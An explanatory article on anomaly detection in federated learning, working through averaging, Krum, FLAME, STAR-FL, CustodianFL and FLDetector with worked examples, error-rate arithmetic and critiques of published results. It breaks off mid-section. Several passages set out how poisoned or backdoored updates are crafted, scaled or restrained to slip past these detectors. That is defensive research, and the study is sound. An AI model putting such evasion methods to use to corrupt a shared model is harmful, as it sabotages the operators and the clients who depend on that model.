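# Anomaly detection in federated learning: flagging abnormal client updates, false alarms and latency

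## What happens in a round of federated training, and what makes an update abnormal?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals, banks or factories. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, the change it proposes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm. The server never receives the data, so it has little information for judging an update that looks wrong.

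*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device training, such as Google's for its Gboard phone keyboard, there may be billions of devices, and each will probably take part only once in training a given model. In cross-silo training, 2 to 100 organisations typically take part, most of them in every round. A server can therefore build up a record on an organisation such as a hospital, but rarely on a phone.

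### One round

The server picks a cohort from the available clients and sends them the current model. Phones usually count as available only when idle, charging and on wi-fi. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result. The server merges the results, often dropping the slowest clients, and uses the merged model to start the next round. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

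The merging step in McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, is a weighted mean:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the model that client k returns in round t, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total for the cohort. If we write the client's update as Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ, the rule is equivalent to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ. Neither formula limits the size of Δₖ.

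Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data are training a model with a single parameter. Nine propose raising it by 0.10 and the tenth proposes lowering it by 0.10. The average is +0.08, so training slows a little. If the tenth client instead multiplies its update by 50 and sends −5.0, the average becomes −0.41, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction by about four times the amount the other nine proposed. If the tenth client knows what the others sent, it can make the average equal any number U by sending 10U − 0.90.

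Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that whenever a server adds up updates with fixed non-zero weights, one client can force the result to be any vector. In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way. The attacker in their proof sees everyone else's updates, which the owner of one phone normally would not, but the cruder attack of multiplying an update by 50 doesn't require this knowledge.

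In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) worked out for linear regression that the harm from an attack depends on the size of the change the attackers make and their share of the total weight. They conclude that an attacker must either send something drastically different and risk exposure or do negligible damage. That is reasonable for crude sabotage, but less so for attacks spread over many rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes known attacks that add a small, consistent bias in every round, which is hard to spot in any single round but eventually sends training off course.

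### Where abnormal updates come from

Many odd updates have no attacker behind them. Avent and colleagues suggest that accidents may be more common than attacks, though usually less damaging. A bug in the software that prepares a client's data might invert the pixels of every image or run words together, and the server cannot look at the data to find out. A cheap camera produces noisy pictures. A user taps "not relevant" by mistake and so creates a wrong label. (A phone that simply drops out is a lesser problem, since plain averaging carries on without it.)

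Other updates are unusual because the client's data are unusual. The 2024 survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* gives the example of a drone flying at high altitude, which may take pictures unlike those of drones over cities. Its update will look strange, but it may also be the most useful one in the cohort, because no other client has similar pictures to train on.

A client can also poison the model deliberately. In untargeted poisoning, the client tries to make the model worse in general, either by adding random noise to its update or by flipping the sign of every number in it, which pushes the model away from what the client learned. Li and colleagues found sign-flipping the more harmful of the two in their simulations. Sign-flipping also leaves the size of the update unchanged, so a simple cap on size doesn't catch it.

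A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants one wrong answer on inputs of its choosing and normal behaviour everywhere else. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, malicious clients trained a model to rate any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. Accuracy tests on ordinary inputs reveal little, since the model still does well on them. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhagoji and others in which attackers controlling 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors, using poisoned updates that looked largely like honest ones.

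Attackers can reach either goal by tampering with the training data and letting the client's software compute the update as usual, or by writing the update themselves. Writing the update lets them do everything that tampering with the data can, and more, such as scaling up a backdoor update so that averaging does not dilute it.

### Why honest updates spread out

If someone dealt all the training examples out to clients at random, each client's data would be a small copy of the whole. Statisticians call such data IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Honest updates would then differ only by sampling noise, and a bad one would have little to hide behind. Federated data are almost never like that. Avent and colleagues list the ways in which clients differ:

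- the inputs vary, as handwriting does in slant and stroke width;
- the mix of labels varies, since kangaroos appear only in Australia and in zoos;
- the same label covers different things, as with parked cars that are under snow in some places;
- the same input deserves different labels, because people disagree about what a sentence expresses;
- some clients hold far more data than others.

Each of these makes honest updates differ more from one another. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) measured how far the weights of a federated model drift from those of a model trained from the same starting point on pooled data. The gap grew in every layer as clients went from IID data to two classes each, then to one. The paper attributes this gap to the distance between each client's mix of data and the population's.

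*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) examined individual clients by comparing how each client's model and the shared model group the same 128 test inputs, based on which artificial neurons each input activates. A parameter α controlled how alike the clients' data were, with lower values meaning less alike. At α = 10, all clients settled at similar scores. At α = 0.1, scores rose overall and some clients stayed permanently apart from the rest, although every client was honest. In a second test, one client in ten had its data corrupted with noise, rotation or blur, and it stood out clearly round after round. But that test used α = 1, where honest clients are still fairly similar, so it doesn't show whether a corrupted client would stand out at α = 0.1, where some honest clients are outliers themselves.

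Karimireddy and colleagues show the same problem with a toy example in which about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1. The true mean is close to 0, but any rule that selects a typical or middle client returns +1 or −1. They then trained a digit recogniser with 20 clients, none of them malicious, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When each client held different digits, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Taking the median of each parameter reached 80.36%, and Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 89.90%. The median and Krum models had learned only the two or three most common digits. On IID data, all three methods scored above 97%.

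Malicious updates can also look normal. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, malicious clients copy one honest client's update exactly, so that its data count several times over. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and non-IID data, accuracy fell to 64% under the median rule but stayed at 93% under plain averaging. No test of a single update could identify the copies as malicious, because they are identical to an honest update and a detector measures only abnormality.

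*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) states that no meaningful guarantee of robustness is possible without a bound on how much honest clients' data differ. Good results on fairly uniform clients therefore carry over poorly to more varied ones. In a test on 50 clients, 5 of them compromised, the detector in *FedEDAuth* (2026) flagged no honest clients, but the paper says the margin would probably be narrower on more varied data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) attributes the frequent failures of detection during training to non-IID data.

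### Flagging a client and robust aggregation

A server can respond to bad updates in two ways. With the ten updates from earlier, it can flag the tenth client, drop its −5.0 and average the other nine, or it can take the median of all ten without flagging any client. Both methods give +0.10. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, call the first approach detection-based and the second prevention-based, though the second is usually called robust aggregation.

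Flagging a client lets someone repair the device, investigate the organisation or withhold a payment, but a mistaken flag can harm that client. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damaged reputation, exclusion from later tasks and lost income among the consequences for an honest participant. Robust aggregation avoids accusing clients, but it can still discard honest updates. Krum in its basic form discards every update but one, and nobody records the loss of honest updates as errors. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports work by Touat and others showing that classical robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which especially affects minority groups.

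A system also need not permanently remove a client it flags. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client for that round only. They argue that attackers may attack in some rounds and behave normally in others, and that permanent removal would also exclude some honest clients.

(Using federated learning to train an anomaly detector, say for network intrusions or failing machines, is a different subject despite the similar name.)

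### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a detector examines 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the operator then tests the finished model on 200 images that carry the attacker's trigger.

| What the operator counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Malicious clients, flagged | 8 |
| Malicious clients, not flagged | 2 |
| Honest clients, flagged | 9 |
| Honest clients, not flagged | 81 |
| Triggered images that get the attacker's label | 150 |
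| Triggered images that get any other label | 50 |

The usual measures follow directly:

- False positive rate, the share of honest clients that the detector flags: 9 / 90 = 10%.
- False negative rate, the share of malicious clients that it misses: 2 / 10 = 20%.
- Detection accuracy, the share of all clients that it classifies correctly: (8 + 81) / 100 = 89%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 8 / 17 = 47%.
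- Attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer: 150 / 200 = 75%.

Accuracy is the least informative of these, because a detector that never flagged anyone would score 90% here, better than the one in the table. Precision depends heavily on how rare attackers are. With 1 malicious client in 100 and the same two error rates, only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. The attack success rate describes the model, not the detector. It can be high even when the detector catches most attackers, because the two it missed may be enough for the attack to succeed.

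Whether a rate is per round or per run also matters. If each round had a 10% false positive rate and flagged honest clients at random, a client that took part in 20 rounds would have an 88% chance of being flagged at least once. With non-IID data, the false positives are not random, and the same unusual clients are likely to get most of the flags.

Accuracy depends on the two error rates, so readers can check whether published figures are consistent. Accuracy must equal the honest share times (1 − false positive rate) plus the malicious share times (1 − false negative rate). For one detector under one combined attack, with 30% of clients malicious, Dou and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate of 0.00. Those error rates would give an accuracy of 0.30, not 0.70. The figures are consistent if the two error rates were swapped, and other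 rows of the same results also fit that explanation.

### Two kinds of latency

Added time is how much longer checking makes a round, in wall-clock time. Catching a bad client may also take many rounds. Detection delay is the number of rounds, or of the client's own submissions, between its first bad update and the flag. Another invented example shows both on a timeline.

| Timeline | Point | Event |
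|---|---|---|
| One round | 0 s | The server sends out the model |
| One round | 160 s | The last accepted update arrives |
| One round | 168 s | The server finishes checking |
| One round | 170 s | The server has merged the updates |
| Whole run | Rounds 1–25 | Warm-up: the detector gathers history |
| Whole run | Round 50 | A client sends its first bad update, and the server merges it |
| Whole run | Round 53 | The same client sends a second, and the server merges it |
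| Whole run | Round 56 | The client sends a third, and the server flags it |

The added time is 8 seconds, about 5% of a 162-second round, which comes to a little over two hours over 1,000 rounds. Checking early arrivals while waiting for slow clients would reduce the added time but not the amount of computing. The detection delay is six rounds, or about 17 minutes. The client submitted only two updates in that time because it sat out the other rounds, and both bad updates went into the model.

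A client that misbehaves during warm-up may escape notice. SafeFL, Dou and colleagues' detector, collects the shared models from the first 25 or 30 rounds before it can build the artificial test data it uses to judge clients. Until then, it uses a simpler grouping method. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) follows a client that turns malicious only after the warm-up, which is an easier test than an attack that starts in round 1. The client's reported loss (its error on its own data) then fluctuates visibly, and the server reduces the client's weight for several rounds.

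For phones, a delay counted in submissions may be meaningless, because a detector that needs a second submission can't flag a client that takes part only once. An operator can also reduce the time that detection adds to each round by accepting a longer delay before a bad client is caught. Checking only every fifth round cuts the average added time to a fifth, but a bad client can then go unexamined for up to four rounds.

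## How can a server spot a bad update by comparing it with others in the same round?

Once a cohort's updates have arrived, the server can compare them with one another before merging any. This requires no records of earlier rounds and no test data, but most of the cohort must be honest, because the other updates are the server's only evidence of what a normal update looks like.

### Length, distance and angle

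An update holds one number per parameter, so we can treat it as an arrow. Suppose a model has only two parameters and seven clients send updates. Clients A to E are honest. F sends an honest update multiplied by four, and G sends an honest update with both signs flipped.

| Client | Update | Length | Distance from (1, 1) | Cosine similarity with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
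| B, honest | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| C, honest | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| D, honest | (1.1, 1.2) | 1.63 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| E, honest | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| F, bad | (4.0, 4.0) | 5.66 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| G, bad | (−1.0, −1.0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | −1.00 |

The length of an update u, written ‖u‖, is √(u₁² + u₂²). The distance between two updates is the length of their difference. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them:

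cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Scaling an update up or down does not change it. The last two columns use (1, 1) as the centre because it is the median of the seven updates in each coordinate. With millions of parameters, the formulas just have more terms.

F is 13 times as far from the centre as the most distant honest client, but it points in exactly the right direction, so a check on angles alone would pass it. G's length is no greater than A's, so a cap on length would pass it, but a check on angles would catch its cosine of −1. A check on distance would catch both, but it is harder to use in practice because no fixed value counts as far. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) measured honest updates on three datasets and found that they became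 shorter as training went on, so a cut-off that suits the early rounds is too loose later.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that heavy training on poisoned data tends to turn an update away from the others, and that scaling the update up makes it longer. An attacker can also restrain the training so that both angle and length stay within the honest range. The attacker can check this in advance by training a clean model on its own data and comparing the backdoored model with it. None of the three measures separates such an update from honest ones.

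### Krum's score

The score that Krum, the merging rule from the previous section, gives each update can also be used for detection. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of bad clients the operator wants to guard against. With seven updates and two bad clients, the score uses the three nearest neighbours.

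A's three nearest neighbours are B, C and D, each at a squared distance of 0.05:

score(A) = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15

G's three nearest are E, A and B:

score(G) = 6.50 + 8.00 + 8.45 = 22.95

F scores 51.15, while the highest-scoring honest client, E, scores only 0.48. Krum therefore selects A, and the two bad updates stand out.

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat a simpler rule, which adds up the squared distances from each update to all the others and selects the update with the smallest total. Suppose F moves far away, to (31.1, 30.8), and G moves to (6, 6), which is now the average of all seven updates. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the simpler rule selects G. Krum leaves the remote update out of the honest clients' scores, which stay below 0.5, while G's is 145.

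The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove for Krum requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, which seven updates with two bad ones just satisfy. The honest updates must also come from one common distribution and lie close together. For n = 7 and f = 2, the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from the true average must be less than about 1/7.3 of that average's length. The five honest updates in the table have an average of length 1.43, so the limit is 0.19, but their typical distance is about 0.24. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this example, although Krum handles it without trouble.

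*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later proved an error bound for a slightly changed Krum, which counts the n − f nearest updates and tolerates any number of attackers f below half the number of clients n. The squared error of the result is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the spread among honest updates. With seven clients, this multiplier is 10 for two attackers and 24 for three. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as attackers approach half of the clients, and it also weakens as honest updates differ more from each other.

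Krum ranks updates but has no cut-off between good and bad. A variant called multi-Krum or m-Krum averages the m best-ranked updates instead of keeping only one. An operator who keeps five of ten discards half the updates in every round, even when nobody attacks. If each discarded update counts as a flag, the false positive rate in a clean round is 50%.

Both Krum and multi-Krum did poorly in later tests. Like Karimireddy and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that Krum lost accuracy on non-IID data. Its accuracy was the same whatever the attack and whether 30 or 50 of 100 clients were malicious. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested multi-Krum against stronger attacks in *FedVal*. Multi-Krum failed to converge when 40% of clients sent manipulated updates, and it did worse than plain averaging when 20% planted a backdoor through their training data. The researchers were promoting a rival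 method, but small differences in tuning can't explain failures this large.

### Clustering

Clustering algorithms group similar updates without anyone specifying what a bad update looks like. An early detector, Auror (2016), split updates into two groups and treated the smaller one as malicious. It used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre. Nguyen and colleagues point out that k-means produces two groups even when there is no attacker, so the server discards updates from honest clients. They also point out that if attackers plant several different backdoors at once, two groups are too few, and some bad updates end up grouped with honest ones.

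FLAME, their own method, has five steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of updates.
2. An algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for a dense group containing more than half the cohort. It chooses the number of groups itself and leaves out points that fit nowhere. The server drops those.
3. The server takes the median length of all the updates, including the dropped ones, and shrinks any longer update to that length.
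4. It averages what remains.
5. It adds random noise to the result, in proportion to the median length, to wash out any backdoor that survived.

Of the seven updates, FLAME removes G because its cosine distance from every other update is about 2. It keeps F, which points in the same direction as the honest updates. The server then scales down any update longer than the median length of 1.50, which shrinks F from (4.0, 4.0) to about (1.06, 1.06) and D slightly. The average before noise is (0.98, 1.03), close to the five honest updates' average of (0.98, 1.04). FLAME has neutralised F without flagging it, so an operator looking for clients to investigate would learn about G but not F.

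Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME knowing that its filter would miss some bad updates. An attacker who controls both the angle and length of an update can evade the filter, so they rely on the noise for those cases. The filter can also remove honest clients. Because it needs only a bare majority in the dense group, it could discard nearly half the cohort in a clean round with varied data.

DeepSight (Rieger and others, 2022) compares the returned models' responses to inputs as well as their parameters. In the tests in *Venomancer* (2024), the server feeds each model 20,000 random inputs, repeats this for three random seeds and records the activations of the output layer. The server needs no real data because the aim is only to see which models respond alike. Models trained towards the same end can respond alike even when they differ in millions of small ways, and grouping them by response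 reveals that similarity.

In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) tested Krum and FLAME on non-IID data with 50 clients, half of them taking part in each round. The malicious clients relabelled one class of examples as another, and the researchers measured the share of that class the final model still recognised. With 25% of clients malicious, the share was 81% under Krum and 85% under FLAME on a dataset of clothing pictures, but 0.2% under both on one of two network-traffic datasets. With 10% malicious, it was 60% under Krum and 75% under FLAME on the same traffic data. FLAME assumes that a majority of clients are honest, which was true in all these tests, but it still failed on the traffic data when 25% were malicious.

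Their own detector, GShield, kept the share at 77% in the worst of these cases. It also uses k-means with two groups, applied to the similarities between updates to the model's last layer. During the opening rounds, it treats the larger group as honest and records the mean and standard deviation of that group's similarity scores. In later rounds, it flags any client whose score lies too many standard deviations from that mean. It therefore doesn't have to flag a client in every round, but it requires the first 5 to 15 rounds to be free of attackers. The experimenters ensured this in their tests by keeping malicious clients out of those rounds.

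### Principal components and autoencoders

Distances between updates with millions of parameters are slow to compute, and irrelevant differences can hide the important ones. Several detectors therefore compress the updates first. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and describes each point only by its position along those directions. *Venomancer* describes an earlier defence, RFLBAT, which compresses the updates this way, clusters them with k-means and uses cosine similarity to decide which clusters come from honest clients.

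In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) use only the update to the last layer, where they expect a backdoor to tie the trigger to its target label. They reduce it to two principal components and split the cohort into two groups with k-means. They then compute the average cosine similarity within each group and treat the group with the higher average as suspect. They reason that attackers produce similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates vary more because they train on different data. FLAME relies on the opposite assumption, that the dense group is the honest one. Either assumption can hold, because updates cluster both when honest clients have IID data and when attackers use the same method.

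A second check, covered in the next section, compares each client with its own past behaviour. The paper is inconsistent about how to combine the two checks. In the text, the server removes an update only if both checks flag it, but in the published algorithm it removes an update if either check does. If the clustering flags five of ten clients in a clean round and the history check flags two, the first rule removes at most two honest clients, while the second removes between five and seven.

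With 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor attack success rate was 3.6% on clothing pictures, compared with 100% under plain averaging. It was 4.1% instead of 77.5% on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and 7% instead of 52% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.4, 5.5 and 5.6 percentage points respectively. On more skewed data, the attack success rate rose to 20.1% for clothing and 13% for CIFAR-10.

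It's less clear how much of this the clustering achieved. After filtering, STAR-FL also reverses the step for any parameter on which the remaining clients disagree about the direction. With 10% of clients malicious, this reversal alone cut the attack success rate to 1.3% on the clothing dataset, compared with 2.3% for the full system. On CIFAR-10 the full system did better, at 3.2% against 4.7%. Tabassum and Wu measure accuracy and attack success, but not how many honest clients the filter removed.

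Li and colleagues let a neural network learn the compression. A variational autoencoder has two halves: an encoder that squeezes its input into a short code, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the code. It rebuilds inputs like those it trained on well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before federated training begins, the server trains a model of the same design on public data and saves the weights after every step.
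2. It takes a random sample of those weights each time, to keep the input small, and trains the autoencoder on the samples. The code has 100 numbers.
3. In each federated round, it passes every client's update through the autoencoder and records the reconstruction error.
4. It excludes every client whose error is above the round's mean and averages the rest.

In tests with 100 clients per round, 20 to 50 of them malicious, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attackers caught) ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a backdoor in handwriting recognition. The public data were the test portions of the same datasets the clients held, which is about as favourable as public data can be.

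The cut-off at the mean worked because many attackers were present. If 70 honest clients have errors around 1 and 30 attackers have errors around 10, the mean is 3.7, which separates the two groups. With one attacker among 100 clients, the mean drops to 1.09. If honest errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, about a third of the honest clients are then above the cut-off. With no attackers, roughly half are. Li and colleagues tested the detector with only honest clients and found a negligible loss of accuracy. The model can evidently do without half its updates, but the detector still wrongly excludes the clients that sent them.

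### CustodianFL: a cheap check, then a strict one

The detectors described so far tend to remove a client whether or not there is an attack. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes CustodianFL, which addresses this by running a strict test only in rounds that already look suspicious. Han and colleagues presented the current version at a security workshop in February 2026. CustodianFL also produces cryptographic proofs that the server ran the checks honestly, which a later section covers.

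In the first stage, the server uses cosine similarity to compare each client's model with the shared model from the previous round and with the same client's previous model. If either similarity is below a threshold γ for any client, the second stage begins. Otherwise, the server merges all the clients' models. The first round has no earlier models to compare with, so it always goes to the second stage. To save time, the server compares only the second-to-last layer, which in one of the test models has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters.

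Han and colleagues tested thresholds (γ) from 0.5 to 0.9 with four malicious clients out of ten. At γ = 0.5, the first stage was correct at least 93% of the time for every attack they tested.

The second stage gives each client a score:

Lᵢ = ‖wᵢ − w‖

Here wᵢ is the client's model and w is the previous shared model. The server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cohort's scores and removes every client whose score is above μ + λσ. A λ of 0.5 worked best among values from 0.5 to 3.

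Since wᵢ − w is the client's update, this score is the update's length. For the seven updates in the table, the mean length is 2.04 and the standard deviation is 1.60, so λ = 0.5 puts the cut-off at 2.84. F, at 5.66, is over the cut-off. G, at 1.41, is below the mean, so it would pass at any positive λ.

The first stage may not stop G either, because it compares whole models rather than updates. If the layer's weights have length 10 and an update has length 1, the cosine between the old layer and the new one can't fall below 0.995, whatever the update's direction. To bring it down to 0.5, a client must move the layer by at least 87% of its length. Random or zeroed weights can do that, but a sign-flipped update late in training, when updates are small, would probably pass both stages. The main tests didn't cover this case, since their four attacks were random weights, zeroed weights, label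 flipping and model replacement.

An extended version, designed for attackers who know the defence, does better here. It runs m-Krum on the current round's models to estimate an honest centre, then measures each model's distance from that centre. If we take (1, 1) as the centre in the example, the cut-off at λ = 0.5 is 1.99, and the distances of F (4.24) and G (2.83) both exceed it.

### Why three standard deviations cannot work with ten clients

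Han and colleagues call their second stage an application of the three-sigma rule, which treats anything more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. But their best λ was only 0.5 standard deviations, largely because an outlier also raises the standard deviation used to judge it.

Let d be the largest deviation from the mean among n scores. Deviations always sum to zero, so the other n − 1 must add up to −d. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, and the total is then d²/(n − 1). CustodianFL computes the variance σ² by dividing the sum of squares by n − 1, so:

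(n − 1)σ² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1)

Rearranging gives the limit:

d/σ ≤ (n − 1)/√n

For ten clients this limit is 9/√10, or about 2.85, so even an update a million times too long would be less than three standard deviations from the mean. A three-sigma rule can flag a client only if the round has at least eleven clients. In the seven-client example the limit is 2.27 and F scores 2.26, so a cut-off at λ = 3 would have missed an update four times too long.

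Several attackers make matters worse, since they pull the mean towards themselves. If k of the n clients are malicious and have identical scores, the most that they can deviate is:

d/σ ≤ √((n − k)(n − 1) / (nk))

| Attackers among ten clients | Largest deviation they can all reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

If the attackers' scores differ, one may exceed the figure in the table, but then another must fall below it. Han and colleagues chose λ with four in ten clients attacking. At that share, any λ of 1.5 or more must miss at least one attacker, and λ = 1 leaves little room for variation among the honest clients, so 0.5 was the only comfortable choice on their list.

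Larger cohorts barely help if the share of attackers stays the same. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, the limit is 1.22 standard deviations. When 10% of clients are attackers, the limit approaches 3 as the cohort grows but never reaches it, so a three-sigma rule can't catch all of them, however large the cohort is.

The low λ can cause many false alarms. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them are more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so in a clean round of ten clients, the second stage would remove about three honest ones. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its upper bound on the chance of wrongly flagging an honest client is 70% at λ = 0.5.

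During an attack the problem largely disappears, because the attackers' four distant scores raise the mean so much that the honest clients' scores all fall well below the cut-off. In one test, attackers sent random weights for 100 rounds, and the detector flagged all 400 malicious submissions and no honest ones.

Avoiding false removals in a clean round therefore depends on the first stage not raising an alarm. The first stage checks every client, and a single similarity below γ starts the second stage. If each honest client had a 1% chance per round of falling below γ, the second stage would run in about 10% of clean rounds with ten clients. At 5%, it would run in 40%. Non-IID data raise that chance much more for some clients than for others, although the client most likely to trigger the alarm is not necessarily among those removed. If false alarms occurred in 7% of clean rounds, an average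 honest client would lose its update in about 2% of clean rounds. That rate is tolerable for training a model, but it makes removal poor evidence that a client is malicious.

### When attackers are in the majority by chance

All of these comparisons need honest clients to outnumber attackers in the cohort, or at least to dominate it. An honest majority in the whole population does not ensure this, because the server draws each cohort at random. Valadi and colleagues suggest calculating the risk with the binomial distribution. If a share p of a large population is malicious and the server draws n clients, the chance that exactly k of them are malicious is:

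P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of n. Adding this up for every k from n/2 to n gives the chance q that at least half the cohort is malicious. Over T rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

| Malicious share of population | Cohort size | At least half malicious, per round | At least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
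| 10% | 10 | 0.16% | 80% |
| 20% | 10 | 3.3% | nearly certain |
| 30% | 10 | 15% | nearly certain |
| 10% | 50 | about one in a trillion | negligible |
| 20% | 50 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 50 | 0.24% | 91% |

If 10% of clients are malicious and each round uses ten clients, honest clients can be expected to lose their majority once or twice in 1,000 rounds. Krum fails more often because its original condition allows at most three attackers among ten, and about 13 in 1,000 rounds include four or more.

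Small experiments have the same problem. STAR-FL's tests chose ten of 20 clients at random each round, so if six of the 20 are malicious, they make up at least half the cohort in 7% of rounds. STAR-FL's clustering step can handle this in principle, because it treats the tighter group as suspicious whatever its size. FLAME can't, because its dense group would then consist of the attackers' updates.

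Valadi and colleagues conclude that a server has to guard against many more attackers per round than one would expect from the population's average. Methods that remove a fixed number of clients therefore have to discard more honest updates every round to prepare for the rare round with unusually many attackers.

The risk of drawing too many attackers in a round is greatest when a server picks small random cohorts from a large population, and the server can reduce it by drawing more clients. With the large cohorts typical of phone systems, such a draw is very unlikely unless attackers make up a large part of the population. In a consortium of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, there is no draw, so the share of attackers in each round is the same as in the whole consortium.

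## What does a client's behaviour over earlier rounds reveal?

A hospital whose patients differ from other hospitals' may send unusual updates in every round, but they tend to be unusual in the same way each time. A server that keeps records can therefore compare each client with its own past behaviour as well as with the other clients. Comparing a client with its own past only works if it takes part in more than one round, and it assumes that honest clients behave more predictably than malicious ones.

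### Why honest updates are predictable

Apart from some randomness in training, an honest client's update depends only on the shared model and the client's data. The model changes only a little from one round to the next, and the data usually stay the same, so the change in the update should be small and predictable.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, built the first well-known detector on this idea. They treat a client's update as a gradient g, which gives the rate at which the client's error rises as each parameter rises. The server subtracts a multiple of the merged gradient from the model. For an honest client:

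gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + H · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the shared model in round t, and H is the curvature of the client's error, or how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. With many parameters, H is a matrix called the Hessian.

Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and the client's error is (w − 5)². The gradient is then 2(w − 5) and the curvature is 2. If the shared model moves from w = 1 to w = 2, an honest client's gradient goes from −8 to −6. The formula gives exactly the same new value, −8 + 2 · 1 = −6.

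A client that flips the sign of its gradient reports +8 and then +6. The server predicts 8 + 2 · 1 = 10, so its prediction is off by 4. Without the curvature term, the server would expect each client to repeat its last update, so it would be off by 2 for both clients and could not tell them apart.

The formula holds for any fixed dataset, including a poisoned one, so a client that poisons its data and then trains normally is about as predictable as an honest client. The server can detect such a client if it also scales up the result. If the client in the example multiplies its gradients by 100, the server predicts −798 and receives −600. FLDetector targets clients that manipulate their updates in this way instead of following the training procedure.

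### FLDetector step by step

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It estimates H from recent changes in the shared model and in the merged update, using L-BFGS, a standard way to approximate curvature without computing the whole matrix. One estimate serves for all clients.
2. It multiplies this estimate by the latest change in the model and adds the result to each client's previous update. This gives the predicted update.
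3. It measures the distance between each prediction and what the client sent, then divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round.
4. It averages each client's normalised distances over the last ten rounds to get an anomaly score.
5. It uses a test called the Gap statistic to check whether the scores form more than one cluster. The test compares how tightly the scores group with how tightly random, evenly spread scores would.
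6. If there is more than one cluster, k-means splits the clients into two groups, and the server flags the group with the higher average score.

Unlike Auror, FLDetector therefore doesn't have to flag a client in every round. When it flags any clients, the server removes them and restarts training with the rest. By default, FLDetector begins checking in round 50 because early rounds can be unstable.

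Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that, with IID data, plain averaging and a small learning rate, honest clients have lower expected scores than clients that flip signs in every round. However, the printed proof treats the attacker's previous update as honest, so it covers only the round in which the flipping starts. In the one-parameter example, the gap is 12 in that round and 4 later. The support for FLDetector therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

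### How well FLDetector did

The main test used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Each of 300 writers was a client, and 84 were malicious. One caption gives 28, but the published accuracy figures fit 84. All clients took part in every round, and the malicious ones always attacked.

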